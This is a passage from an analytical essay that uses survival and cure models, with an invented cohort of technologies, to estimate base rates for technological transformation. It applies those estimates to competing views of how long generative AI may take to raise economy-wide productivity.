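| 200 | 86% | 49% |

For the first forty years the two worlds are almost identical. An analyst would need to follow about 1,000 technologies for forty years each before the 3-point gap was twice the standard error, and there have been far fewer than that in history. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) distinguishes whether the equation has a unique solution in principle from whether the available data are enough to find it. The second depends on the length of the follow-up, and the tutorial advises checking it for every dataset.

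*Flexible estimation in cure survival models using Bayesian P-splines* (2013) gives the theoretical condition for sufficient follow-up, which is that the longest follow-up must exceed the longest time to the event. The invented cohort meets this condition, since the oldest pending technology is 60 years old and the slowest success took 50 years. That would put $p$ at 21 percent, the level where the survival curve ends. But the estimate depends on a single technology. In practice, according to *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024), analysts look for a long flat stretch at the end of the curve with many censored cases on it, and the cohort has only one.

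A technology that has not yet transformed the economy may still do so. In 1829 Watt's steam engine was 60 years old and still pending, like the oldest technology in the cohort, and British growth began to speed up the next year. If the longest lag is 61 years, technologies that arrived after 1965 are too recent to help estimate $p$. If we date steam from Newcomen's engine instead, the lag is 120 to 150 years, and almost all twentieth-century technologies are too recent. We can therefore use the historical record to estimate how many technologies have transformed the economy by a given age, but not what share never will.

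The 2013 paper offers a partial solution. It proves, for a related cure model, that short follow-up can still reveal how a characteristic changes the chance of being cured, provided that the same characteristics do not also determine the timing. In principle, then, we could learn that technologies with many uses are more likely to transform the economy than technologies with few, without knowing how many of either kind will. But comparing the two groups would require a long list of technologies, and there may never be one long enough.

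### If pending cases are weaker than the rest

Technologies are usually censored, meaning their outcomes are not yet known, only because they are young. Assuming that pending cases have the same prospects as the others therefore means assuming that recent arrivals resemble older ones.

Older technologies may not be a good guide to how recent ones will turn out, mainly because people forget failures. A list of today's heralded technologies includes many that will be forgotten in fifty years, whereas a list of technologies heralded in 1900 has already lost most of its failures. The older entries on a combined list are therefore disproportionately successes, and a curve built on them is too optimistic about the young ones. The curve could also be too pessimistic, since new technologies can use infrastructure that earlier ones left behind.

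The size of the possible error can be worked out by changing how the ten pending cases are likely to turn out. The table gives the chance that a newly heralded technology transforms the economy, including the 20 percent chance that it never arrives:

| Assumption about the ten pending cases | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prospects as the rest | 14% | 46% | 63% |
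| Three have been superseded | 13% | 39% | 49% |
| Each has half the chance of the rest | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| None will transform | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| All transform in time, if still young enough | 35% | 65% | 75% |

The first three rows differ by only 2 points at 20 years and by 17 at 50. The last two rows require no assumption about how technologies behave, because they are the lowest and highest figures that the cohort allows. An analyst who distrusts the curve can report those limits instead. The range between them is wide, but at 20 years it excludes the 60 and 80 percent that two of the simple rules produced.

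### A stricter bar

So far, the hypothetical technologies have counted as successes if they raised productivity growth across the economy. Suppose success instead requires a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and only the technology that took 50 years meets that standard. The other five successes become pending cases rather than failures, because they are still in use and their effects may still be growing, as steam's were in 1830.

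If all five are now 70 years old, then seven technologies reached age 50 without having cleared the stricter bar, and one of them cleared it that year. The survival curve gives a chance of 1 in 7, or 11 percent after allowing for technologies that never arrive. The simple rules now give 5 percent (1 of 20), 20 percent (1 of 5) and 80 percent (16 of 20). The highest of these three figures is sixteen times the lowest, compared with less than three times under the lower bar. The stricter the bar, the more the estimate depends on how pending cases are counted, and the less it depends on observed outcomes.

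The 11 percent is also fragile, because it relies on one success. Without it, the curve would have given zero at every age. A zero would mean only that no technology had met the criterion yet, and would not prove that none can.

### Three technologies as an analyst in 1990 would have scored them

In 1990, solar cells had been on the general market for seven years by WIPO's dating. Counting them as a failure then would have been much too early, since electricity at the same age drove only 0.3 percent of factory machinery. A survival curve would have counted those seven years without assuming that solar power would succeed or fail. Solar cells have since spread very widely, but after 43 years on the market they have still not raised growth across an economy. They may never do so, because they make the same electricity that factories already had. On the productivity bar, solar power is still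 a pending case in 2026, and an analyst who had predicted its success in 1990 would not yet have been proved right.

The electric car is harder to classify. In 1990, counting from 1900, it was 90 years old and petrol cars had long displaced it, so a careful analyst would have recorded it as superseded, which would have proved wrong within about 25 years. The medical version of competing outcomes does not cover this case, because patients who die do not return. Fink and colleagues avoid the difficulty by counting from 1973, which would have made the electric car a 17-year-old pending case in 1990.

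A base rate should probably count the electric car twice, once for the lead-battery car that petrol replaced and once for the modern one that arrived later. Someone asked in 1935 whether the electric cars then on sale would change the economy would have been right to say no. But the modern car can only be counted after the revival, and an analyst in 1990 could not reliably tell which abandoned technologies would be revived.

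The airship is the simplest of the three cases and best shows how optimism can mislead. A German company began carrying paying passengers by airship in 1910. In 1936 the *Hindenburg* started a regular service across the North Atlantic, three years before aeroplanes offered one. An analyst in 1936 who counted promising technologies as successes would have included the airship. The *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, passenger airship service ended, and aeroplanes later took over the routes.

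By 1990 the airship should have been recorded as "superseded at age 27". Omitting it because it never finished its course would have removed a real failure from the record. Treating it as censored at 27 would have been nearly as bad, because the curve would then be estimated as if the airship had kept the same chance as technologies still on sale.

### What published base rates do with pending cases

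Published success rates vary a lot, and much of the variation comes from the rule and the bar that each count uses.

*Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) examines 101 articles from leading science journals in 1979–83, each of which clearly promised a major medical application. By 2003, 27 of the technologies had been tested in a published randomised trial, 19 of them with at least one positive result. Five were in licensed clinical use, and only one was in wide use. The success rate is 27, 19, 5 or 1 percent, depending on which of these stages counts as success. Each rate counts every technology that had not reached the chosen stage within 20 to 24 years as a failure.

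That window is short for medicine. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years from a basic discovery to the first highly cited study in humans, among discoveries that got that far. A highly cited study comes later than a first trial, so the 27 percent may not be a large underestimate. The 1 percent in wide use almost certainly understates the eventual share, though it would have to rise a great deal to look encouraging.

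*Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, an August 2024 column in *The Economist*, followed technologies through the research firm Gartner's "hype cycle", in which excitement gives way to a "trough of disillusionment" and then to recovery. It found that perhaps a fifth of technologies went through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that entered the trough did not recover. The column does not explain its method, but it says some technologies had not come back "or at least not yet", so it seems to count pending cases as failures. If so, a technology that entered the trough in 2022 had only two years to recover before being counted as a failure. The 60 percent is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share that never recover, at least among the technologies Gartner chose to track.

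Japan has probably the longest record of checked forecasts. Since the early 1970s its government has regularly asked experts which advances would occur over the next 30 years, and later panels have gone back to see what happened. They sort topics into fully realised, partially realised and not realised, as NISTEP, the country's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, explains. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results for five surveys, each checked roughly twenty years on:

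| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1970–71) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

People usually quote the combined figure, about 70 percent. Requiring full realisation cuts it to between 10 and 28 percent, a larger change than any rule for pending cases made to the invented cohort at 20 years. The table is also relevant to whether new cases resemble old ones, because full realisation fell with every survey even though each survey's topics had about the same time to come true. One likely reason is that later surveys included more topics in basic science.

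According to NISTEP, assessors scored 530 of the first survey's 644 topics. They included the topics forecast to come true before 1991, but seem to have included later-dated ones only if they had already come true. This leaves out pending topics but keeps early successes. If none of the other 114 had come true, the success rate would fall from 64 percent to 53 percent. Most of the topics are about whether something works, so the surveys are better evidence of how many heralded technologies arrive than of how many transform an economy. The 80 percent in the invented cohort is generous by comparison.

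Histories of great achievements leave out the most cases. To get a starting estimate of how long human-level AI might take, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had set themselves and reached, with a median of 75 years. The list has no failures or pending cases, and Davidson acknowledges that it suffers from selection bias. Such a project has a 50 percent chance of success in its first 50 years on an optimistic reading of the list, but about 14 percent on a reading that allows for the bias.

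The same report uses pending cases as a check. It supposes that scientific fields were trying to build about ten transformative technologies in 2020, and puts the expected number of successes within a decade below 0.5. Any estimate that implies many more successes is suspect. The invented survival curve would fail a similar check, because it predicts about 1.6 transformations in the next ten years from its own pending technologies, whereas the real economy has had three or four since 1769. A real list that gave such a curve would almost certainly be missing many forgotten failures.

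Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* is a clear example of the Kaplan–Meier method. It covers conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and keeps the unsolved ones in the calculation as censored cases. The survival curve closely fits a constant chance of resolution of about 0.6 percent a year, which means that 26 percent of conjectures are resolved within 50 years and half within 117.

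Even with the right method, the list of conjectures can bias the estimate of how quickly they are resolved. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make resolution look too quick. Conjectures may also become famous because they are unusually hard, which would make it look too slow.

A survival curve can also go out of date. Bergal's data run to 2020, when people solved nearly all conjectures without AI. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometric conjecture open since 1946, and The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that it is one of several long-standing problems AI has helped to settle. If AI has raised the yearly chance of resolution, the half-life of 117 years fits the past but is too long for the conjectures still open. A curve fitted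 to past technologies would go out of date in the same way if something shortened the time firms need to rebuild and reorganise, and correcting it would take decades of new cases.

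## Does the historical lag carry over to AI, and what base rate results?

Electricity and computers were each on the market for about four decades before they sped up American productivity growth. If generative AI, which is four years old, takes as long, it will transform the economy in the 2060s. Most people who reject that forecast accept this history, but think AI avoids some of the obstacles that slowed electricity and computers, or can remove them itself.

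### The case for a long lag

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI with electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from three later stages: developing products, adopting them, and adapting organisations and laws to them. Better methods directly speed up only invention, so the forecast would change little even if models improved faster than Kapoor and Narayanan expect.

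Slow adoption also makes products improve more slowly, because developers learn what to fix by watching people use them. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because engineers could not safely put more cars on the road until the previous deployment had gone well. Narayanan argues in slides for a World Bank conference that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing.

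Daly of the San Francisco Fed takes a similar view. Banks now use AI to review loan documents and check finished applications, which saves money but leaves the lending process unchanged. Daly compares this to attaching an electric motor to a factory floor designed for steam. Asked whether AI needs as long a wait as electricity did, Daly's answer is "Maybe, but we are already well into it", counting from the 1940s and 1950s. If the lag began then, little of it could remain even if it is long overall.

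### The case for a short lag

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". His main evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

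*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that slow precedents may not apply to systems that can speed up their own integration. According to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), AI can itself prepare, carry out, monitor and check economic activity, work that people had to do around earlier machines. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, adds a second route to faster transformation in *Import AI 458*. He thinks developers may soon build a system able to develop its own successor, which would "utterly transform the economy".

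Amodei and Clark sell AI, which is a reason to discount their optimism. Amodei's spending plans are better evidence of what he believes. He is confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers will pay for it. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, Anthropic would need about $1 trillion worth of computing a year by the end of 2027. Amodei will not buy that much, because the company would go bankrupt if demand arrived even a year late.

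### AI can use networks that already exist

American manufacturers waited decades for cheap electricity from regional networks. AI's customers already have computers, phones and internet connections, so a developer can offer them a new model on the day it is ready. If most of electricity's lag came from building the network, AI's lag should be much shorter.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that giving people access to a tool is different from getting them to use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. Kapoor and Narayanan think instant access has made AI spread only slightly faster, and that it feels much faster because people have to decide whether to use each new tool as soon as they hear of it.

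At least some of the delay in using AI, though, comes from product design, which developers can change quickly. Use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to one automatically. OpenAI removed the obstacle with a software update, whereas an electric utility in 1910 had no similarly quick way to rearrange factories.

User counts are less useful to either side. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it took another year to reach 200 million. That slowdown did not last, and OpenAI's products have since passed a billion weekly users. But Kapoor and Narayanan also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours, which raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent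 of adults after three years, but they were expensive, so people who bought one probably meant to use it.

Computers complicate the claim that existing networks shorten the lag. Firms could plug computers into a power supply they already had, yet computers still took 44 years to raise growth. For much of that time, they were too expensive for firms to own many, whereas AI is cheap to try. Existing networks probably remove part of the historical lag, but firms still need time to change how they work.

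*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares the early stages directly:

| | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1879–82, Edison's lamp and first power station | 1896, Niagara transmission line | – |
| Computing | 1971, microprocessor | 1977, first popular home computers | 1981, IBM PC |
| AI | 2012, AlexNet | 2019, GPT-2 | 2022, ChatGPT |

AI and computing each took about six years to go from breakthrough to product, then about four more to produce a mass standard. The first step took 14 years for electricity. The dates are debatable (GPT-2 was a research release that few people had a use for), but they are not evidence that AI is moving faster than the personal computer did at the same stage.

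### Can AI do the reorganising?

Firms that bought motors or computers had to redesign work, write new procedures and train people. AI can help with this by writing procedures, connecting old software to new and answering staff questions. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts newsletter essay examining the case for a long lag, suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies required firms to restructure the job.

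Patel argues that companies would adopt AI quickly if it could do the work, since they hire people all the time and that is much more trouble. An AI model can read all of a company's messages in minutes, and a company that has vetted one copy can use as many as it likes. He thinks people who blame slow diffusion are often excusing models that can't yet do the job. Patel still hires people for simple text tasks because he can't teach a model over several months as he would an employee.

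The base rate for AI depends on why its effect has been small so far. If firms are slow to adopt a technology that already works, the lag began in 2022. If the models are not yet good enough, the technology that might transform the economy has not arrived, so its lag has not begun and could turn out to be short.

Amodei accepts that better models would help, but says diffusion is a real limit too. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, is easy to install, yet large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups do, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and executives have to justify the cost and plan how to introduce it to thousands of developers. In The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, Clark and Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, discussed similar obstacles, including company data and know-how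 that nobody has written down. Kapoor and Narayanan add that if each organisation's knowledge is unwritten, AI may have to learn it separately in each one, and privacy rules limit how far developers can pool the lessons.

A simple formula shows how much AI would have to do to shorten the lag. Suppose a share $s$ of the historical lag consists of work that AI can do $k$ times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. Then

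$$\text{new lag} = \text{old lag} \times \left(1 - s + \frac{s}{k}\right)$$

With $k = 10$ and an old lag of 40 years:

| Share of the lag that AI can speed up | New lag |
|---|---|
| 25% | 31 years |
| 50% | 22 years |
| 75% | 13 years |
| 90% | 8 years |

Halving the lag therefore requires AI to speed up more than half of it, however fast AI becomes. Nobody has measured $s$. The best evidence on past lags suggests $s$ would have been low for electricity, because factory owners spent most of those decades waiting for cheap power and for old buildings to wear out. Reorganising office work requires fewer buildings and more documents, software and instructions, so $s$ is probably higher for AI. But spending on reorganisation seems to be growing more slowly than in the computer boom of the 1990s, which would be surprising if AI were already doing much of this work cheaply.

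### Reliability, law and the physical world

Among the obstacles, the evidence has changed most for reliability. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay relied on examples such as a sepsis-detection program from the health-records company Epic, which did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. Kapoor and Narayanan had also compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as setting insurance premiums, and found that most used methods that were decades old.

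They still argue that reliability lags behind ability, and a 2026 paper they co-wrote proposes measuring the two separately, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026). In May 2026 they and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticised Google for not publishing the code or the instructions, which ran to thousands of lines, but accepted that there was growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some kinds of tasks without getting stuck. Reliability is a smaller obstacle in software than it was a year earlier. It remains a larger one in hospitals and on roads, where mistakes can do serious harm and testing takes months or years.

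Law and public institutions can also be slow. American air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious. An essay about lawyers on Kapoor and Narayanan's site describes how faster work can move the delay elsewhere. If AI makes lawsuits cheap to file, people will file more of them. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates a two- to fivefold increase, and judges' time would then limit how many disputes the courts could settle.

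Some of these limits are choices. Second Thoughts points out that Kapoor and Narayanan both predict and recommend slow adoption in high-risk fields. Governments could choose differently, and a country with looser rules might move faster. Biological limits are harder to change, but even there the delays vary widely. Amodei mentions that COVID-19 vaccines took about a year and a half to reach the public, while health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine. The COVID-19 vaccines show that people can greatly speed up a regulated process when they want the result badly enough.

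### Will competition force slow firms to hurry?

Second Thoughts raises the possibility that a few bold start-ups or lightly regulated countries will adopt AI early and out-compete everyone else. Customers would then move to the reorganised firms, so the economy could change without waiting for the others to adapt. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* replies that people invoke "competitive pressures" too casually, since new firms also face courts, regulators, old computer systems and political opposition.

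The history of computers favours Technologik. American-owned workplaces in Britain got more out of the same computers than their rivals did, but better-run firms did not quickly replace the rest, and productivity growth in Europe stayed slow for at least a decade after the American surge began. Competition did drive inefficient manufacturers out of business in the United States in the 1920s, but that was four decades after electric power went on sale. AI could strengthen competition by making new firms cheaper to start, but there is little evidence yet of AI-based newcomers displacing established firms outside software.

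### What if AI automates research?

The arguments so far concern how fast firms adopt AI, but AI could also change how fast people invent new things. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reported in February 2026 that the leading American laboratories had begun to automate large parts of their own research and engineering. Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research more generally, citing protein science and the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Amodei estimated in February that AI models were making Anthropic's work 15 to 20 percent faster overall, compared with about 5 percent six months earlier.

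*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) lists economists who think AI could transform productivity within decades, especially if developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. They include Tom Davidson, Philip Trammell, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. The reasoning behind such forecasts is easiest to follow in a simple model of research:

$$g = \frac{\theta R}{A^{\beta}}$$

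Here $g$ is the growth rate of productivity, $R$ is the amount of research, $A$ is the current level of productivity, $\theta$ is a constant, and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. With human researchers, $R$ can grow only about as fast as the research workforce, which keeps productivity growth modest.

Now suppose AI does all the research, and better technology increases the amount of research $R$ in proportion to $A$. Growth is then proportional to $A^{1-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling of productivity makes growth about 41 percent faster, so growth keeps accelerating. If $\beta$ is 2, each doubling halves the growth rate. *Making AI Inevitable* notes sharp falls in the rate of progress in agriculture and cancer research, which suggests that ideas get harder to find. Fully automating research therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth.

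Partial automation speeds up research much less. If AI does a share $s$ of research instantly and people do the rest at the old pace, research goes $1/(1-s)$ times as fast. AI would have to do about one sixth of the research for a 20 percent speed-up, and half of it to double the speed. Amodei makes the same point by citing Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that as some steps get faster, the steps that haven't been sped up increasingly determine the total time.

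The model also assumes that every invention raises output at once. It leaves out the time firms need to retrain staff or replace equipment, so it can't be used to judge whether faster research would shorten the lag. More inventions could even give firms more reorganisation to finish. Sustained acceleration would also break with the historical record. Syverson notes that AI's boosters sometimes claim it will add 5 to 10 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which no new technology has ever done across an economy.

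Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's role in research to keep increasing gradually. They think limits outside AI systems would slow AI's economic effects even if it improved itself. But they concede that self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly.

AI's slow start cannot settle this disagreement. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that gradual early effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, since AI could resemble electricity for ten years and then diverge from it. But a technology that looks exceptional at first could also turn out like the others.

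### When did AI arrive?

A base rate for AI needs a starting date, and the choice matters a great deal. The invented cohort's survival curve, $S(t)$, gives a way to see how much. For a technology that is now $a$ years old and still pending, the chance of transformation within the next 20 years is

$$1 - \frac{S(a+20)}{S(a)}$$

Applied to AI, with 2026 as the present, this gives:

| AI's arrival date | Event | Age in 2026 | Calculation | Chance of transformation by 2046 |
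|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 4 | 1 − 0.831/1 | 17% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, an image-recognition program, shows what large neural networks can do | 14 | 1 − 0.712/0.923 | 23% |
| 1990 | Start of AI's commercial phase in Daly's timeline | 36 | 1 − 0.214/0.712 | 70% |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth conference launches AI as a field | 70 | The oldest technology in the cohort is 60 | No answer |

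The best date for AI's arrival is 2022, when the product whose effects are in question first came into wide use. AlexNet was a research result, so 2012 is a date of invention. The 1956 conference was earlier still, and its organisers hoped to make significant progress in two months.

The 1990 date is harder to dismiss, because companies sold products based on machine learning in that decade. But like the expert systems of the 1980s, those products could not do what generative AI does, so their slow progress is weak evidence about generative AI. The 70 percent figure is also statistically weak, because it depends on five technologies that reached age 40 without having transformed the economy, three of which transformed it at age 40 or 50. If the cohort included more technologies that never transformed the economy, the estimate for an old technology that hasn't yet done so would be much lower.

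Even the 17 percent is uncertain, with a standard 95 percent interval of 4 to 53 percent, because only two technologies in the cohort transformed the economy by age 20. The cohort is also invented, so the figures show how the answer changes with each assumption and don't forecast what AI will do.

### How much a shorter lag changes the answer

If AI passes through the same stages in half the time, then each of its years counts as two years for an older technology. By 2046 it will be 24 years old, equivalent to a 48-year-old technology in the cohort. The curve at 48 stands at 0.427, so the chance of transformation is 57 percent. Other speeds give:

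| AI's lags compared with past ones | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 8% | 17% | 29% |
| Three quarters as long | 8% | 29% | 57% |
| Half as long | 17% | 57% | At least 79% |
| A quarter as long | 77% | At least 77% | At least 77% |

The "at least" entries fall beyond the oldest technology in the cohort, so the curve gives only a minimum there.

Over 20 years, the treatment of pending cases matters much less than the length of the lag. The more plausible assumptions about pending cases move the 17 percent estimate by only a point or two, and even the extreme ones keep it between about 12 and 44 percent. Halving the lag raises it to 57 percent. A forecaster interested in the next two decades should therefore put more effort into estimating AI's speed than into deciding how to count pending cases.

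Someone unsure about the speed can average the results. Equal weights on normal and half-length lags give a 37 percent chance by 2046, and each additional 10 percentage points of weight on the shorter lag adds 4 points. But Kapoor and Narayanan's remark about being entirely wrong suggests a different mixture, in which AI either behaves like past technologies or transforms the economy within a few years. If the fast outcome has a 25 percent chance, the total is 38 percent, and most of it comes from that one judgement.

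If AI had been moving ten times as fast as past technologies since 2022, it would now be equivalent to a 40-year-old technology, and there would have been a 57 percent chance that it had already transformed the economy. It hasn't, which is mild evidence against a tenfold speed-up that began in 2022. This doesn't count against lags half as long as past ones, because AI would then be equivalent to an 8-year-old technology, and nothing in the cohort transformed the economy before age 10. It also doesn't count against a speed-up that begins only when better AI arrives.

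Electricity and computers had help from earlier technologies, and their lags already reflect it. AI's ability to use existing networks therefore justifies a shorter lag only to the extent that AI gets more help than those technologies did.

### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of transformation

A forecast that AI will be able to do most jobs by some date is a forecast of arrival, so the relevant base rate is how often, and how soon, developers achieve ambitious technical goals. A forecast that AI will have raised growth across the economy needs a second base rate, for how often, and how soon, technologies that work go on to raise growth. Predicting economic effects from a capability forecast therefore requires adding a lag, but a direct forecast of economic effects already includes one, and adding another would count the delay twice.

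The usual definitions of AGI make it easy to count the lag twice. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kapoor and Narayanan object that this describes the state of the world rather than an AI system. However capable an AI is, for example, it can't outperform medical researchers unless people let it run large experiments on patients. If a forecaster predicts AGI in this sense for 2045, that date already includes the time that firms and regulators need, so it would be wrong to add 40 years and get 2085.

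The opposite mistake is to ignore the lag. In 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defines parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A system could pass those exams without being able to do a job, or without any firm using it. A forecast of transformation based on that date would need to add time for the gap between passing exams and doing jobs, and more time for the lag.

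Amodei forecasts AI's arrival separately from its economic effect. In February 2026 he gave 50 percent odds that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and 90 percent odds within ten. He estimated that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow one or two years later, or at most five. Revenue of that size would still not prove that AI had transformed society, since $1 trillion would be about 2 percent of the world's annual wages, which Patel puts at more than $50 trillion.

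The table below applies three lags to Amodei's capability forecast. For simplicity, it assumes a 50 percent chance that such AI arrives in 2029, a 40 percent chance that it arrives in 2036 and a 10 percent chance that it arrives too late to matter here.

| Lag after capable AI arrives | Transformation by 2036 | By 2046 | By 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented cohort's | 0% | 7% | 15% |
| Half the cohort's | 4% | 21% | 62% |
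| Five years, with transformation certain | 50% | 90% | 90% |

The first row gives 7 percent by 2046, less than the 17 percent for generative AI, because its lag starts when far more capable AI arrives instead of in 2022. It is probably too low, because firms that are now cleaning up their data, changing approval rules and training staff for today's AI will have finished some of the work by then. The last row is probably too high, because it treats Amodei's longest estimate for revenue as a lag to economy-wide growth and assumes that nothing could prevent the growth. The same capability forecast gives a chance of transformation by 2046 of anywhere from 7 to 90 percent, depending on the lag assumed.
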